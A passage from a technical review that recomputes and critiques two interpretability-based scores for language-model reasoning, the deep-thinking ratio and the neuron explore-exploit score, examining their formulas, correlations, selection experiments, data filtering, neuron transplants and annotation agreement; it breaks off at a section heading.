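$$p_{t,l} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,h_{t,l})$$

They then measure how far each of these distributions is from the final one, $p_{t,L}$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With H for entropy,

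$$D_{t,l} = H\!\left(\frac{p_{t,L}+p_{t,l}}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_{t,L}) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_{t,l})$$

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions. Its maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms and 0.69 with natural logarithms. Chen, Peng and colleagues don't state which base they use, but it must be 2, because they get usable results with a threshold of 0.75, and the divergence could never exceed that with natural logarithms.

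The settling depth $c_t$ is the first layer at which the divergence is no greater than a threshold g. A token counts as deep-thinking if its settling depth falls in the last part of the network, which a depth fraction ρ marks off. DTR is the share of such tokens in the response:

$$c_t = \min\{l : D_{t,l}\le g\}, \qquad \mathrm{DTR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[c_t \ge \lceil \rho L\rceil\big]$$

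The reported settings are g = 0.5 and ρ = 0.85. In a ten-layer model, ρL is 8.5, which rounds up to 9, so only tokens that settle at layer 9 or 10 count as deep-thinking.

Suppose that such a model has just written "6 + 7 =" and has a vocabulary of three tokens: "13", "12" and "the". The final layer gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Layer 8 still favours "the", with 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The average of the two distributions is 0.5, 0.195 and 0.305, which has an entropy of 1.48 bits. The entropies of the two distributions are 0.52 and 1.30, and half their sum is 0.91. The divergence at layer 8 is therefore about 0.58, still above the threshold. Layer 9 gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the same calculation yields 0.10. If the earlier layers are further off than layer 8, the token settles at layer 9 and counts as deep-thinking:

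| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence for "13" | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Divergence for another token | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0 |

The second token shows a weakness in the definition. Its divergence drops below 0.5 at layer 3, rises above it again, and stays below 0.5 from layer 9 onward. Chen, Peng and colleagues count the token as settled at layer 3, although its prediction keeps changing after that.

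In *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) use the same g and ρ but require the divergence to stay below the threshold, so they count this token as deep. They also apply the model's final normalisation before $W_U$, which the original formula omits. On three smaller reasoning models and fairly easy tasks, they classified 46% to 76% of all tokens as deep, compared with 13.9% and 19.0% in the two example responses that Chen, Peng and colleagues print.

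The two papers also disagree about which tokens are deep. In the one response that Chen, Peng and colleagues plot layer by layer, function words such as "and" and "is" settle early, while results after an equals sign and final answers settle late, which fits the idea that late settling reflects something like mental effort. Yauw and colleagues find that spacing, punctuation and function words dominate the deep tokens. Common tokens will dominate any category that includes half the text, so this doesn't show that punctuation settles later than numbers. But it does make "deep-thinking" a doubtful name for what the count measures, at least under the stricter definition.

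### The correlations with accuracy

Chen, Peng and colleagues compared DTR with accuracy on eight model variants and four benchmarks. Six variants are OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The other two are DeepSeek-R1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The benchmarks are AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the HMMT 2025 mathematics competition and GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Each model wrote 25 responses per question.

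For each of the 32 combinations, the authors sorted the responses into five equal bins by score and correlated the bins with their average accuracies. The mean correlations were:

| Score | Mean r over 32 combinations |
|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 |
| Self-certainty | 0.605 |
| Reversed length (shorter is better) | 0.594 |
| Negative entropy | 0.571 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.527 |
| Negative perplexity | 0.219 |

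DTR's correlation was positive in 30 of the 32 cases. Both exceptions were on AIME 2024, where the correlation was −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort and −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. In the second case, reversed length had a correlation of 0.869.

The averages understate how well reversed length performs against DTR. Reversed length beats DTR in 12 of the 32 cases, and its average is lowered mainly by one model variant, GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, for which longer responses were more accurate on three of the four benchmarks. Without that variant, reversed length averages 0.747 and DTR 0.677. So for models that already reason at length, preferring short responses predicts accuracy at least as well as DTR does, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals. DTR's advantage is that it still correlated positively with accuracy for the low-effort variant, where assuming that shorter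 is better would have been wrong.

The comparison with the confidence scores is less reliable because two of the baselines contradict each other. Perplexity is $e^{-\mathrm{LogProb}}$, so negative perplexity and mean log-probability rank responses identically and should produce the same five bins with the same accuracies. Yet for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort on AIME 2025, the reported correlations are 0.616 for log-probability and −0.677 for negative perplexity, a difference of 1.29. If two quantities both rise from bin to bin, their correlations with the same five accuracies can differ by at most about 1.22. At least one of the two columns must therefore come from a different calculation than the one the paper describes.

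Chen, Peng and colleagues also used accuracies to settle on the details of the score. They tried several thresholds and depth fractions on GPQA with GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, one of the 32 combinations, and found that a threshold of 0.25 gave a flatter relation between score and accuracy than 0.5. (By their definition, a lower depth fraction lets in more layers and so more tokens, although they describe it as stricter.) The choice of divergence matters even more. With GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025, the correlation was 0.869 with Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.698 with Kullback–Leibler divergence. Jensen–Shannon may well be the better measure, since Kullback–Leibler is very sensitive to tokens with tiny probabilities. But because the correlation changes sign with the choice of divergence, there is little reason to trust the underlying idea on a new task without checking.

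DTR can't be used to compare models, either. When GPT-OSS-120B was switched from low to high effort, its accuracy rose but its DTR fell. The paper suggests that the model spreads its work over more tokens, each of which needs less revision in the late layers, and warns that DTR may not be comparable across models or modes. Checkpoints merged from an Instruct and a Thinking model differ in much the same way as these effort settings, so ranking them by DTR could easily place less accurate checkpoints higher.

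### What five bins do to a correlation

A high correlation across five bins can come from a useful score or a nearly useless one. The table gives the accuracy in each bin for two invented scores, both for a model that answers 70% of questions correctly. The bins are evenly spaced in score.

| | Bin 1 (lowest) | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Bin 5 (highest) | r over the bins | AUROC from bin membership |
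|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 68% | 69% | 70% | 71% | 72% | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Second score | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Both correlations are perfect because each set of five points lies on a rising line. But picking a response from the top bin instead of at random gains 2 percentage points of accuracy with the first score and 20 with the second. The correlation between each response's bin number and whether that response is correct is 0.03 for the first score and 0.31 for the second. Averaging within bins removes the scatter among individual responses, so the correlation between the binned points doesn't depend on how steep the line is. A table of these correlations therefore omits the slope, which is what matters for selection.

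A correlation computed from only five points is also unstable. If five pairs of numbers are unrelated and normally distributed, r is above 0.5 or below −0.5 about 39% of the time. Any single cell of the table, including the −0.657, is therefore weak evidence in either direction. The overall pattern is more convincing, because chance would be very unlikely to make 30 of 32 correlations positive, even though many of the combinations share questions and models.

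Question difficulty is an obvious possible cause of the pattern. Suppose a benchmark has one easy question that a model gets right 90% of the time and one hard question that it gets right 30% of the time. Responses to the easy question have a DTR of around 0.20 and responses to the hard one around 0.14, but within each question DTR is unrelated to correctness. If the responses to both questions are sorted by DTR into the same five bins, the two lowest bins contain only the hard question, the two highest only the easy one, and the middle bin half of each, so the accuracies are 30%, 30%, 60%, 90% and 90%. With evenly spaced bins, r is 0.95, even though DTR is useless for choosing a response to either question.

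Binning each question's 25 responses separately, five to a bin, would remove this effect, because every bin would then contain the same questions in equal numbers. Chen, Peng and colleagues write only that they partition the sampled responses into quantile bins, following the analysis in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). This most naturally means that they pooled the questions. If so, the 0.687 mixes differences between questions with differences between attempts at the same question, and the correlations don't show how much each contributes. The baselines have the same problem, since length and confidence also vary with difficulty.

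### Think@n

The selection experiment avoids this problem, because it compares responses to the same question. Chen, Peng and colleagues call the method Think@n. For each question:

1. The model writes the first 50 tokens of 48 responses.
2. The method computes the DTR of each opening and keeps the 24 highest.
3. The model finishes those 24 responses.
4. A majority vote among them decides the answer.

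So Think@n filters responses before a vote and doesn't pick a single best response.

The experiments tested it with GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort and with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and the results are averages over ten trials. The baselines were a vote among all 48 responses and votes among the shortest half, the longest half and the half whose openings had the highest self-certainty. Voting among the longest half never beat voting among all 48. The table gives the other accuracies in percent.

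| Model and benchmark | Average accuracy | Vote, all 48 | Vote, shortest half | Vote, highest self-certainty | Think@n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 80.0 | 92.7 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 81.6 | 92.7 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 93.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 62.6 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 69.9 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
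| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 81.2 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 86.3 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 55.7 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 66.9 | 67.8 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 69.7 |

Think@n never does worse than the full vote and beats it by 1.5 points on average. Most of its gain over average accuracy comes from the vote itself. The AIME and HMMT sets have 30 problems each, so the two largest gains over the full vote, both with Qwen3-4B, are one problem each. Think@n beats the self-certainty filter in seven of eight cases. With Qwen3-4B, the shortest half beats the full vote on two benchmarks, ties on one and loses on one, so it does not consistently underperform the full vote as the paper's summary claims.

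Think@n uses 48% to 50% fewer tokens than generating every response in full, but any method that drops half the responses after 50 tokens would achieve the same reduction. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B uses 307,600 tokens per problem for 48 full responses. Half of that is 153,800, and the first 50 tokens of the 24 dropped responses add 1,200. The total is 155,000, close to the 155,400 reported for Think@n.

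The obvious control is therefore a vote among 24 responses chosen at random, which would use slightly less compute than Think@n. The paper doesn't report one. Extra responses improve a vote little once there are a few dozen, so a random half would probably come close to the full vote. If it did, DTR would explain the 1.5-point gain but not the saving, which random selection would also achieve. The self-certainty filter is a poor substitute for this control because it may reduce accuracy. With GPT-OSS-120B, it scores below the full vote on three benchmarks.

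Subtracting the abandoned openings from the token counts shows that the responses Think@n kept were about as long as the average response, or up to about 2% longer, in all eight cases. Length therefore can't explain the gains. But incorrect responses from these models tend to be longer, so removing many of them should have left a shorter set. It didn't, which suggests that the filter changes the mix of correct and incorrect responses only slightly. A small change could still change the result of the vote on a problem where two answers have nearly equal support.

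It's also odd that 50 tokens should be enough, since the first 50 tokens of both example responses in the paper restate a geometry problem. In a test of opening lengths on AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B, Think@n scored 94.7% with 50 tokens, between 92.0% and 92.7% with 100 to 2,000 tokens, and 94.0% with complete responses. These differences amount to less than one problem, so they don't show whether more text helps or hurts. The paper then fixes the length at 50 and reports the same 94.7% as its main result for this benchmark, which slightly favours Think@n. The full vote scores 92.7% in the main comparison but 90.0% in the test of opening lengths, with the same model, benchmark and token count, so Think@n's lead is either 2.0 or 4.7 points.

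## How the neuron explore-exploit score is computed

The neuron explore-exploit score (NEX), which Chen, Feng and colleagues introduced in February 2026, is based on when each neuron first becomes active in a response and whether it continues to be used. Neuron agreement ignores this order and treats a response as one set of active neurons. The idea behind NEX is that many new neurons become active while a model explores, and that the exploration was useful if the next steps rely on the same neurons.

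The calculation first gives every neuron a weight between −1 and 1, using the model's responses to 100 unlabelled problems. It then scores each response by how much of its activation falls on neurons with positive weights. A checkpoint's score is the average score of its responses to the 100 problems.

### Marking the phases

For each token, NEX uses only the 2,000 largest positive activations. This leaves out negative activations, which can affect the hidden state just as strongly.

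The next step cuts the response into rows of 32 tokens. A neuron belongs to the set $N_r$ if its activation is among the top 2,000 for at least one token in row r. The novelty slope is the number of neurons that appear for the first time in that row, divided by the number of tokens $|T_r|$:

$$s_r = \frac{|N_r \setminus (N_1\cup\dots\cup N_{r-1})|}{|T_r|}$$

In the first row every active neuron is new. After that the slope falls steeply, because the model has already used most of the neurons the problem needs. Chen, Feng and colleagues show three later rows with slopes of 1.4, 0.53 and 0.09, or about 45, 17 and 3 new neurons in 32 tokens. Although each row has up to 64,000 recorded activations, a few new neurons can determine whether it counts as exploration. They describe the row with 3 new neurons as exploration and the row with 17 as exploitation, which is possible because they compare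 each slope with the trend in its own response.

To remove the trend, the method fits $a + b\log(1+r)$ to $\log(1+s_r)$ over the whole response and subtracts the fitted line. It then subtracts the median of the remainders and divides by their median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme rows barely affect. For example, if a row has a slope of 1.4, $\log(1+s_r)$ is about 0.88. If the trend at that row is 0.48, the median remainder is 0 and the median absolute deviation is 0.2, the normalised value $z_r$ is $(0.88 - 0.48)/0.2 = 2$.

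A two-state hidden Markov model then labels the rows. It assumes that values in each state are normally distributed, with a separate mean and variance for each state, and that the state tends to persist from one row to the next. The state with the higher mean is called the E-phase (exploration) and the other the X-phase (exploitation). These names are an interpretation, which was checked against human labels of the text.

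The probability of staying in the same state is fixed at 0.95. A short excursion into the other state and back replaces two stays with two switches, which makes the sequence $(0.95/0.05)^2 = 361$ times less likely before considering the data. If the X and E states have means of 0 and 2 and both variances are 1, a row with a value of 2 is about 7.4 times more likely in the E state than in the X state. Two such rows favour an excursion by a factor of about 55, and it takes three, with a factor of about 403, to exceed 361. Any phase that lasts only one row merges into its longer neighbour.

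### From phases to neuron weights

An E-phase and the X-phase that follows it form a cycle. The reuse share of cycle i measures how much the X-phase depends on neurons that first appeared in the E-phase:

$$\text{reuse}_i = \frac{\text{activation in the X-phase of neurons first seen in the E-phase}}{\text{activation in the X-phase of all recorded neurons}}$$

The paper gives an example from a problem about painting the faces of a 5×5×5 cube. In one E-phase, the model drew up a table of painted and unpainted squares, and the reuse share was 0.74. In another E-phase of the same response, it counted 11 painted squares instead of 12 and started again, and the reuse share was 0.

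Progress compares a cycle's reuse share with the median of all the cycles in the same response. Consolidation measures how far the novelty slope drops from the E-phase to the X-phase:

$$\text{progress}_i = \text{reuse}_i - \operatorname{median}_j(\text{reuse}_j), \qquad \text{cons}_i = 1 - \frac{\text{median slope in the X-phase}}{\text{median slope in the E-phase}}$$

Consolidation is clipped to the range 0 to 1. A cycle is productive (the paper says "effective") if progress and consolidation are both positive, and redundant otherwise. Consolidation will nearly always be positive, because the E-phase is by construction the one with more new neurons, and the slope tends to fall through the response anyway. Whether a cycle is productive therefore depends almost entirely on progress.

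A strength gate removes weak cycles. A cycle counts only if the median slope in its E-phase is above the median slope of the whole response.

Each neuron k has two running totals, $m_k^+$ for productive cycles and $m_k^-$ for redundant ones. A cycle changes the totals only for neurons that first appeared in its E-phase. If $\alpha_{k,i}$ is the neuron's activation when it first appeared, a productive cycle adds $\alpha_{k,i}\cdot\text{progress}_i\cdot\text{cons}_i$ to $m_k^+$, and a redundant one adds $\alpha_{k,i}\cdot|\text{progress}_i|$ to $m_k^-$. After all the responses, the weight is

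$$w_k = \tanh(\ln r_k) = \frac{r_k^2-1}{r_k^2+1}, \qquad r_k = \frac{m_k^+ + \epsilon}{m_k^- + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ prevents division by zero. The second form follows from $\tanh x = (e^{2x}-1)/(e^{2x}+1)$ with $x = \ln r_k$. A neuron with twice as much in the productive total as in the redundant one gets a weight of 0.6, and one with equal totals gets 0.

To score a response y, let $b_k(y)$ be the sum of neuron k's recorded activations over all its tokens. The score, which the paper calls the Good-Mass Fraction, is

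$$\text{Score}(y) = \frac{\sum_k b_k(y)\,\max(w_k,0)}{\sum_k b_k(y)\,|w_k|}$$

It runs from 0 to 1. Once the weights exist, scoring a new response doesn't require finding its phases.

### An example with three cycles

Here is an invented response with three cycles. Its phases are equally long and each has a constant slope, so the median slope of the whole response is 4 and every cycle passes the strength gate.

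| | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope in the E-phase | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Slope in the X-phase | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Consolidation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Reuse share | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Progress | +0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Multiplier for its new neurons | +0.16 | 0 | −0.20 |

Neuron A first appears in cycle 1 with an activation of 5, which adds 5 × 0.16 = 0.8 to its productive total. Neuron B first appears in cycle 2, the median cycle, so it changes nothing. Neuron C first appears in cycle 3 with an activation of 3, which adds 0.6 to its redundant total.

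A neuron can first appear only once per response, so if this were the only response, A would have a weight of almost exactly 1 and C a weight of almost exactly −1. Suppose a second response adds 0.4 to A's redundant total and 0.2 to C's productive total. A's ratio is then 2, so its weight is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. C's ratio is 1/3, so its weight is (1/9 − 1)/(1/9 + 1) = −0.8. B's weight is still 0.

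If a new response has total activations of 50 for A, 100 for B and 25 for C, the positive part is 50 × 0.6 = 30 and the negative part is 25 × 0.8 = 20. The score is 30/(30 + 20) = 0.6, and B doesn't affect it even though B was the most active neuron.

The formula does not account for how much evidence each weight is based on. A neuron gets a weight of 1 whether it first appeared in a productive cycle in one response or in 100. Rarely active neurons each add little to the score, but a response may use many of them.

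### A poor response also has productive cycles

Subtracting the median compares a cycle only with other cycles in the same response. If the reuse shares in the example were 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 instead of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10, the model would make hardly any use of what it explored, but the first cycle would still count as productive, with a progress of +0.02. Its reuse share would be only half that of the cycle that counted as redundant in the original example. In one of the paper's examples, a passage with a reuse share of 0.09 counts as productive because other cycles in that response had lower shares.

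When a weak response and a strong one contribute to the same weights, the weak one counts for less because its progress values are closer to zero. This doesn't help if all of a model's responses are weak. If every reuse share is a tenth as large, both totals shrink by the same factor and the ratio $r_k$ stays the same, apart from the negligible effect of ε. Adding a constant to every reuse share also leaves $r_k$ unchanged, because the median rises by the same amount. The overall level of reuse therefore doesn't directly affect the weights. This matters when comparing checkpoints, because by default each checkpoint's weights come from its own responses.

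The calculation does not take into account whether the final answer is correct. A response that follows a wrong idea to the end can have the same pattern of reuse as a correct one. NEX can predict correctness only if the neurons that receive positive weights are more active in correct responses, which has to be tested empirically.

### Early exploration has an advantage

The reuse share also depends on how many neurons a cycle introduces and how common they are. An E-phase near the start can introduce neurons that the model uses throughout the response, while one near the end may introduce only a few dozen that the model had not used until then. The early cycle will usually have the higher reuse share, even if the later idea was just as useful. Chen, Feng and colleagues remove the downward trend from the slopes before marking the phases, but not from the reuse shares.

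The strength gate adds to this advantage because it uses the original slopes instead of the normalised ones. Suppose a response has 300 rows and its slope falls in proportion to 1/r. The median slope is roughly the value at row 150, so any E-phase before that row passes the gate if it's above the trend. At row 240, an E-phase has to recruit about 1.6 times as many neurons as the trend to pass.

The paper's examples are consistent with this. A reuse share of 0.74 would be hard to reach once a response has used the common neurons, so the table of painted squares probably came early. In a second problem, about counting binary numbers, the productive passage deals with three-digit numbers and the redundant one returns to seven-digit numbers, so the redundant passage probably came later. Two problems prove little. It would be easy to compare each cycle with cycles at the same position in other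 responses, and without that comparison, the "productive" label may partly reflect how early a cycle occurs.

If so, the score will tend to fall as responses get longer, because neurons that usually appear late have more time to appear, and these tend to have negative weights.

### What the method requires

NEX needs a model's activations, which companies don't provide when they offer the model only through an interface. A 20,000-token response yields 40 million recorded activations, although NEX needs only a summary of them per row and per response. Learning the weights takes one pass over the responses to the 100 problems for each candidate model.

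The score also needs long responses. Chen, Feng and colleagues warn that very short ones may not contain enough structure for the hidden Markov model. A response with only one cycle contributes nothing to any weight, because its reuse share is its own median and its progress is therefore exactly zero. If every response in the set of 100 problems has at most one cycle, all the weights are zero, and the score is zero by definition. Models that reason at length produce enough cycles, but a model that answers directly may not, since a 500-token answer has only 16 rows, which leaves little room for a second cycle.

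According to the paper, fixed-length rows may also not suit some response formats, and the method doesn't cover the attention parts of the network. The paper recommends comparing scores only within one series of related models.

### Choosing the best of three responses

Chen, Feng and colleagues tested how well the score ranks responses to the same question, using 20 variants of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that handles images as well as text. Each variant wrote three responses per question, and the researchers compared the accuracy of the highest-scoring, lowest-scoring and randomly chosen responses. The highest-scoring responses were more accurate than the lowest-scoring ones in 19 of the 20 variants. In 16 variants, the highest-scoring responses were at least as accurate as the random ones, and the random ones were at least as accurate as the lowest-scoring ones.

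A useless score would get the first comparison right in about half of the variants, so the result is hard to attribute to luck. The evidence is weaker than 20 independent tests would provide, because neighbouring variants blend the same two models in slightly different proportions. Every comparison uses responses to the same question, so question difficulty can't explain the result.

Comparing with the lowest-scoring response overstates the method's benefit, however, because nobody would choose that response in practice. A user gains only the difference in accuracy between choosing the highest-scoring response and choosing at random. In the four variants where the order failed, either the random choice beat the highest-scoring response or the lowest-scoring response beat the random choice. The counts also don't measure the user's gain in points of accuracy.

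The test compares NEX only with random choice. It omits majority vote, which is possible whenever two of the three answers agree, and average log-probability, which takes almost no computation. The most important missing baseline is choosing the shortest response. When several responses to a question were correct, the ones NEX selected were shorter than random ones and contained fewer words such as "wait". In one of the paper's examples, the random response has 16,916 tokens and the selected one 4,193. In another, the random response has 21,716 tokens and 135 "wait" markers, while the selected one has 17,345 tokens and 61 markers. Chen, Feng and colleagues interpret this as more efficient reasoning. But the advantage of early exploration could also produce this preference for shorter responses, and since incorrect responses tend to be longer, picking the shortest might work as well as NEX.

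### Filtering training data

The response score was also used to choose training data. Two 30-billion-parameter models, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length, wrote responses to problems from three public collections with 160,114 problems in total. One copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without instruction training, was trained on the 20% of responses with the highest NEX scores. Another copy was trained on the top 20% according to an entropy measure, with the same number of training tokens.

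That measure is the High-Entropy Sum (HES) from *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026). It adds up the entropies of the 0.5% of tokens in a response where the model was most uncertain. Longer responses have more such tokens, so they tend to score higher. Chen, Feng and colleagues describe their version only as a sum of token entropy. If they summed over all tokens, they used a weaker filter, which gave an average accuracy 2.1 points lower than HES in Li and colleagues' experiments.

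The table converts the results into numbers of problems. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports that BRUMO 2025, a competition at Brown University, has 30 problems, like each of the AIME and HMMT sets.

| Benchmark | Trained on top 20% by NEX | Trained on top 20% by HES | Difference in problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% (4 of 30) | 10.0% (3 of 30) | +1 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% (6 of 30) | 13.3% (4 of 30) | +2 |
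| BRUMO 2025 | 16.7% (5 of 30) | 6.7% (2 of 30) | +3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 3.3% (1 of 30) | 6.7% (2 of 30) | −1 |
| GPQA | 22.7% | 11.3% | about +23 of 198, or +51 of 448 |

Over the four mathematics competitions, the student trained on NEX-selected data solved 16 of 120 problems and the other student solved 11. With as much overlap as possible in the problems they solved, they would differ on seven, six solved only by the NEX student and one only by the other. Seven tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven one time in eight. With less overlap, the difference would be even easier to explain by luck.

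All the competition percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems, which suggests a single response to each. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that single-response accuracy on small mathematics benchmarks varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, and recommends averaging at least ten runs. Even eight responses per problem leave considerable noise. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), an unchanged Qwen3-1.7B averaged 20.4%, 21.7% and 27.1% on HMMT 2025 with three different seeds.

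Results also vary with the training seed. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-4B-Base trained with three different seeds. Most standard deviations were between one and three points, but the largest were 5.6 on mathematics and 6.9 on code. The NEX experiment reports one result for each filter on each benchmark, with no measure of this variation.

GPQA has more questions, so luck is a less likely explanation there. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 questions with four options each, of which 198 form the Diamond subset. Chen, Feng and colleagues don't specify which set they used, but random guessing would score 25% on either, and both students scored below that. A score of 11.3% almost certainly means that many responses had no answer the marking program could read. If the student guessed whenever it answered, it answered fewer than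 half the questions. The large gap on GPQA may therefore reflect how often each student finished in the right format rather than how well it reasoned. Training on the long responses that HES favours could easily make a small model run on without reaching an answer.

The experiment also doesn't compare NEX filtering with using a random fifth of the data, the longest or shortest fifth, or the full dataset, so it can't show whether the filtering is useful. Li and colleagues ran most of these comparisons for HES with the larger Qwen3-8B-Base. Averaged over seven sets of competition problems, a random fifth of the data gave 23.9%, the longest fifth 29.1%, the fifth with the highest HES 31.3% and the full set 31.8%. Selecting by length alone thus achieved about 70% of HES's gain over random selection.

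Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base, the base model used in the NEX experiment. It reached 38.1% on AIME 2024 when trained on the fifth of their data with the highest HES and 30.8% when trained on a random fifth, compared with 13.3% for the NEX-filtered student. The comparison isn't direct, because they used different data, three passes through it instead of one and a learning rate four times as high. But it suggests that both students in the NEX experiment were far below what the base model could achieve, so any benefit from the filter may not carry over to a well-trained student.

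### Transplanting neurons

In a third experiment, Chen, Feng and colleagues tested whether the positively weighted neurons improve reasoning. They computed neuron weights for the Thinking variants of Qwen3-VL with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They then copied either the positively or the negatively weighted neurons into the matching Instruct variant, replacing each neuron's parameters in the gate, "up" and output matrices.

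| Neurons copied from Thinking to Instruct | Change in accuracy, 8B | Change in accuracy, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive weight ("effective") | +7.77 points | +1.99 points |
| Negative weight ("redundant") | −0.13 points | −0.69 points |

The figures give little support to the authors' conclusion that transplanting redundant neurons reduces accuracy. If the averages give equal weight to the paper's five benchmarks, one problem in one of the 30-problem competitions changes an average by 0.67 points. Both losses are then equivalent to about one problem or less, and the 32B gain to about three problems, so only the 7.77-point gain is clearly large.

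This intervention can show that replacing a particular set of neurons changes accuracy, but not yet that their role in productive exploration is the reason. The two groups may differ in other ways, especially in size and activity, and the paper doesn't give the size of either group. If early cycles tend to be productive, the positive group will contain many neurons that are active throughout a response, while the negative group will contain many that the model rarely uses. Copying the positive group would then replace much of the computation with the Thinking model's, and copying the negative group would change little. That would produce the same pattern of results even if reuse after exploration were irrelevant. A plot in the paper shows that the two groups have different activation patterns, which fits this explanation as well as it fits the paper's own.

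Earlier work by some of the same authors makes the number of copied neurons and their activity plausible causes. The transplant procedure comes from *ARM*, in which Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) merged models trained for different agent tasks, such as online shopping and office work. To repair a merged model, they copied neurons that were highly active in the specialist model, except those that the merged model needed for other tasks. They didn't consider whether the neurons took part in productive exploration, yet average performance rose by 2.8 points with one set of models and 2.2 with another. They copied only about 2% to 3% of neurons for three of the four tasks, and performance declined as they selected a larger fraction. Their experiments don't include a random-neuron control either.

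A useful control would copy random neurons from the same Thinking model, with the same number and layers as the selected neurons and similar total activation. Their parameters should also differ between the two variants by a similar amount, because copying a neuron that is nearly identical in both changes almost nothing. The positive and negative groups each need their own control, since they may differ in all these respects.

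If matched random neurons raised the 8B model's accuracy by about 8 points, the gain would come from making the Instruct model more like the Thinking model, and the NEX weights would add nothing. If they left accuracy unchanged or reduced it, the weights would have identified neurons that matter more than their activity suggests. An intermediate result would show how much of the gain each explanation accounts for. Repeating the random draw 20 times would also give a range for judging the 1.99-point gain on the 32B model.

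## What human annotation of reasoning phases can validate

NEX finds its phases from neuron activations alone, so calling the stretches with many new neurons "exploration" needs separate evidence. Chen, Feng and colleagues had two annotators read the text of each phase and judge what the model was doing. The annotators' labels mostly matched the algorithm's. This supports the names of the phases, but the annotators didn't judge whether the exploration was useful or the response was correct.

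### Agreement with the algorithm

The text came from Qwen3-4B-Thinking's responses to the 100 problems that NEX uses to learn its weights. The algorithm divided the responses into 2,858 single-phase blocks, and the annotators labelled each block as E-phase or X-phase. Their labels matched the algorithm's on 2,562 blocks, or 89.6%. When the paper splits the blocks into two groups of 1,429, agreement is 98.2% in the E-phase group (1,404 blocks) and 81.0% in the X-phase group (1,158 blocks).

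Two sets of labels match on some blocks by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected from random labels with the same overall frequencies:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The paper doesn't report kappa, but its table has enough information to calculate it. One side's labels are split 50/50 between the phases. If the other side labels a share q of the blocks as E-phase, the expected agreement is 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 0.5 for any q. The observed agreement is 0.896, so kappa is (0.896 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.79, which is well above chance.

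### Missed exploration or false alarms

Kappa doesn't depend on whose labels define the two groups, but the interpretation of the errors does. The table doesn't show whose labels define the groups.

| How the block was labelled | If the groups are the algorithm's labels | If the groups are the annotators' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both: exploration | 1,404 | 1,404 |
| Both: exploitation | 1,158 | 1,158 |
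| Annotators: exploration; algorithm: exploitation | 271 | 25 |
| Annotators: exploitation; algorithm: exploration | 25 | 271 |

Both groups contain 1,429 blocks, which suggests that they come from the algorithm's labels rather than human ones. The algorithm's phases alternate, and NEX pairs each E-phase with the X-phase that follows, so the counts are automatically equal. Human labels would split evenly only by coincidence. Even if every block had an independent 50% chance of either label, an exact tie would occur about 1.5% of the time.

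On that reading, most of the errors are missed exploration, with the algorithm labelling as exploitation 271 blocks that the annotators considered exploration. But Chen, Feng and colleagues write that the algorithm's main failure is the opposite, "over-detection of E-phase". That would be true only if the groups were the annotators' labels.

The difference affects the neuron weights. If the algorithm misses exploration, 19% of its X-phases contain text that people would call exploration, and NEX counts the reuse of neurons there as evidence that earlier exploration was useful. If it over-detects exploration, 16% of its E-phases are ordinary calculation, and neurons that first appear in them are weighted for exploration that didn't happen. Publishing the full two-by-two table would show which error the algorithm makes.

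### How the annotators worked

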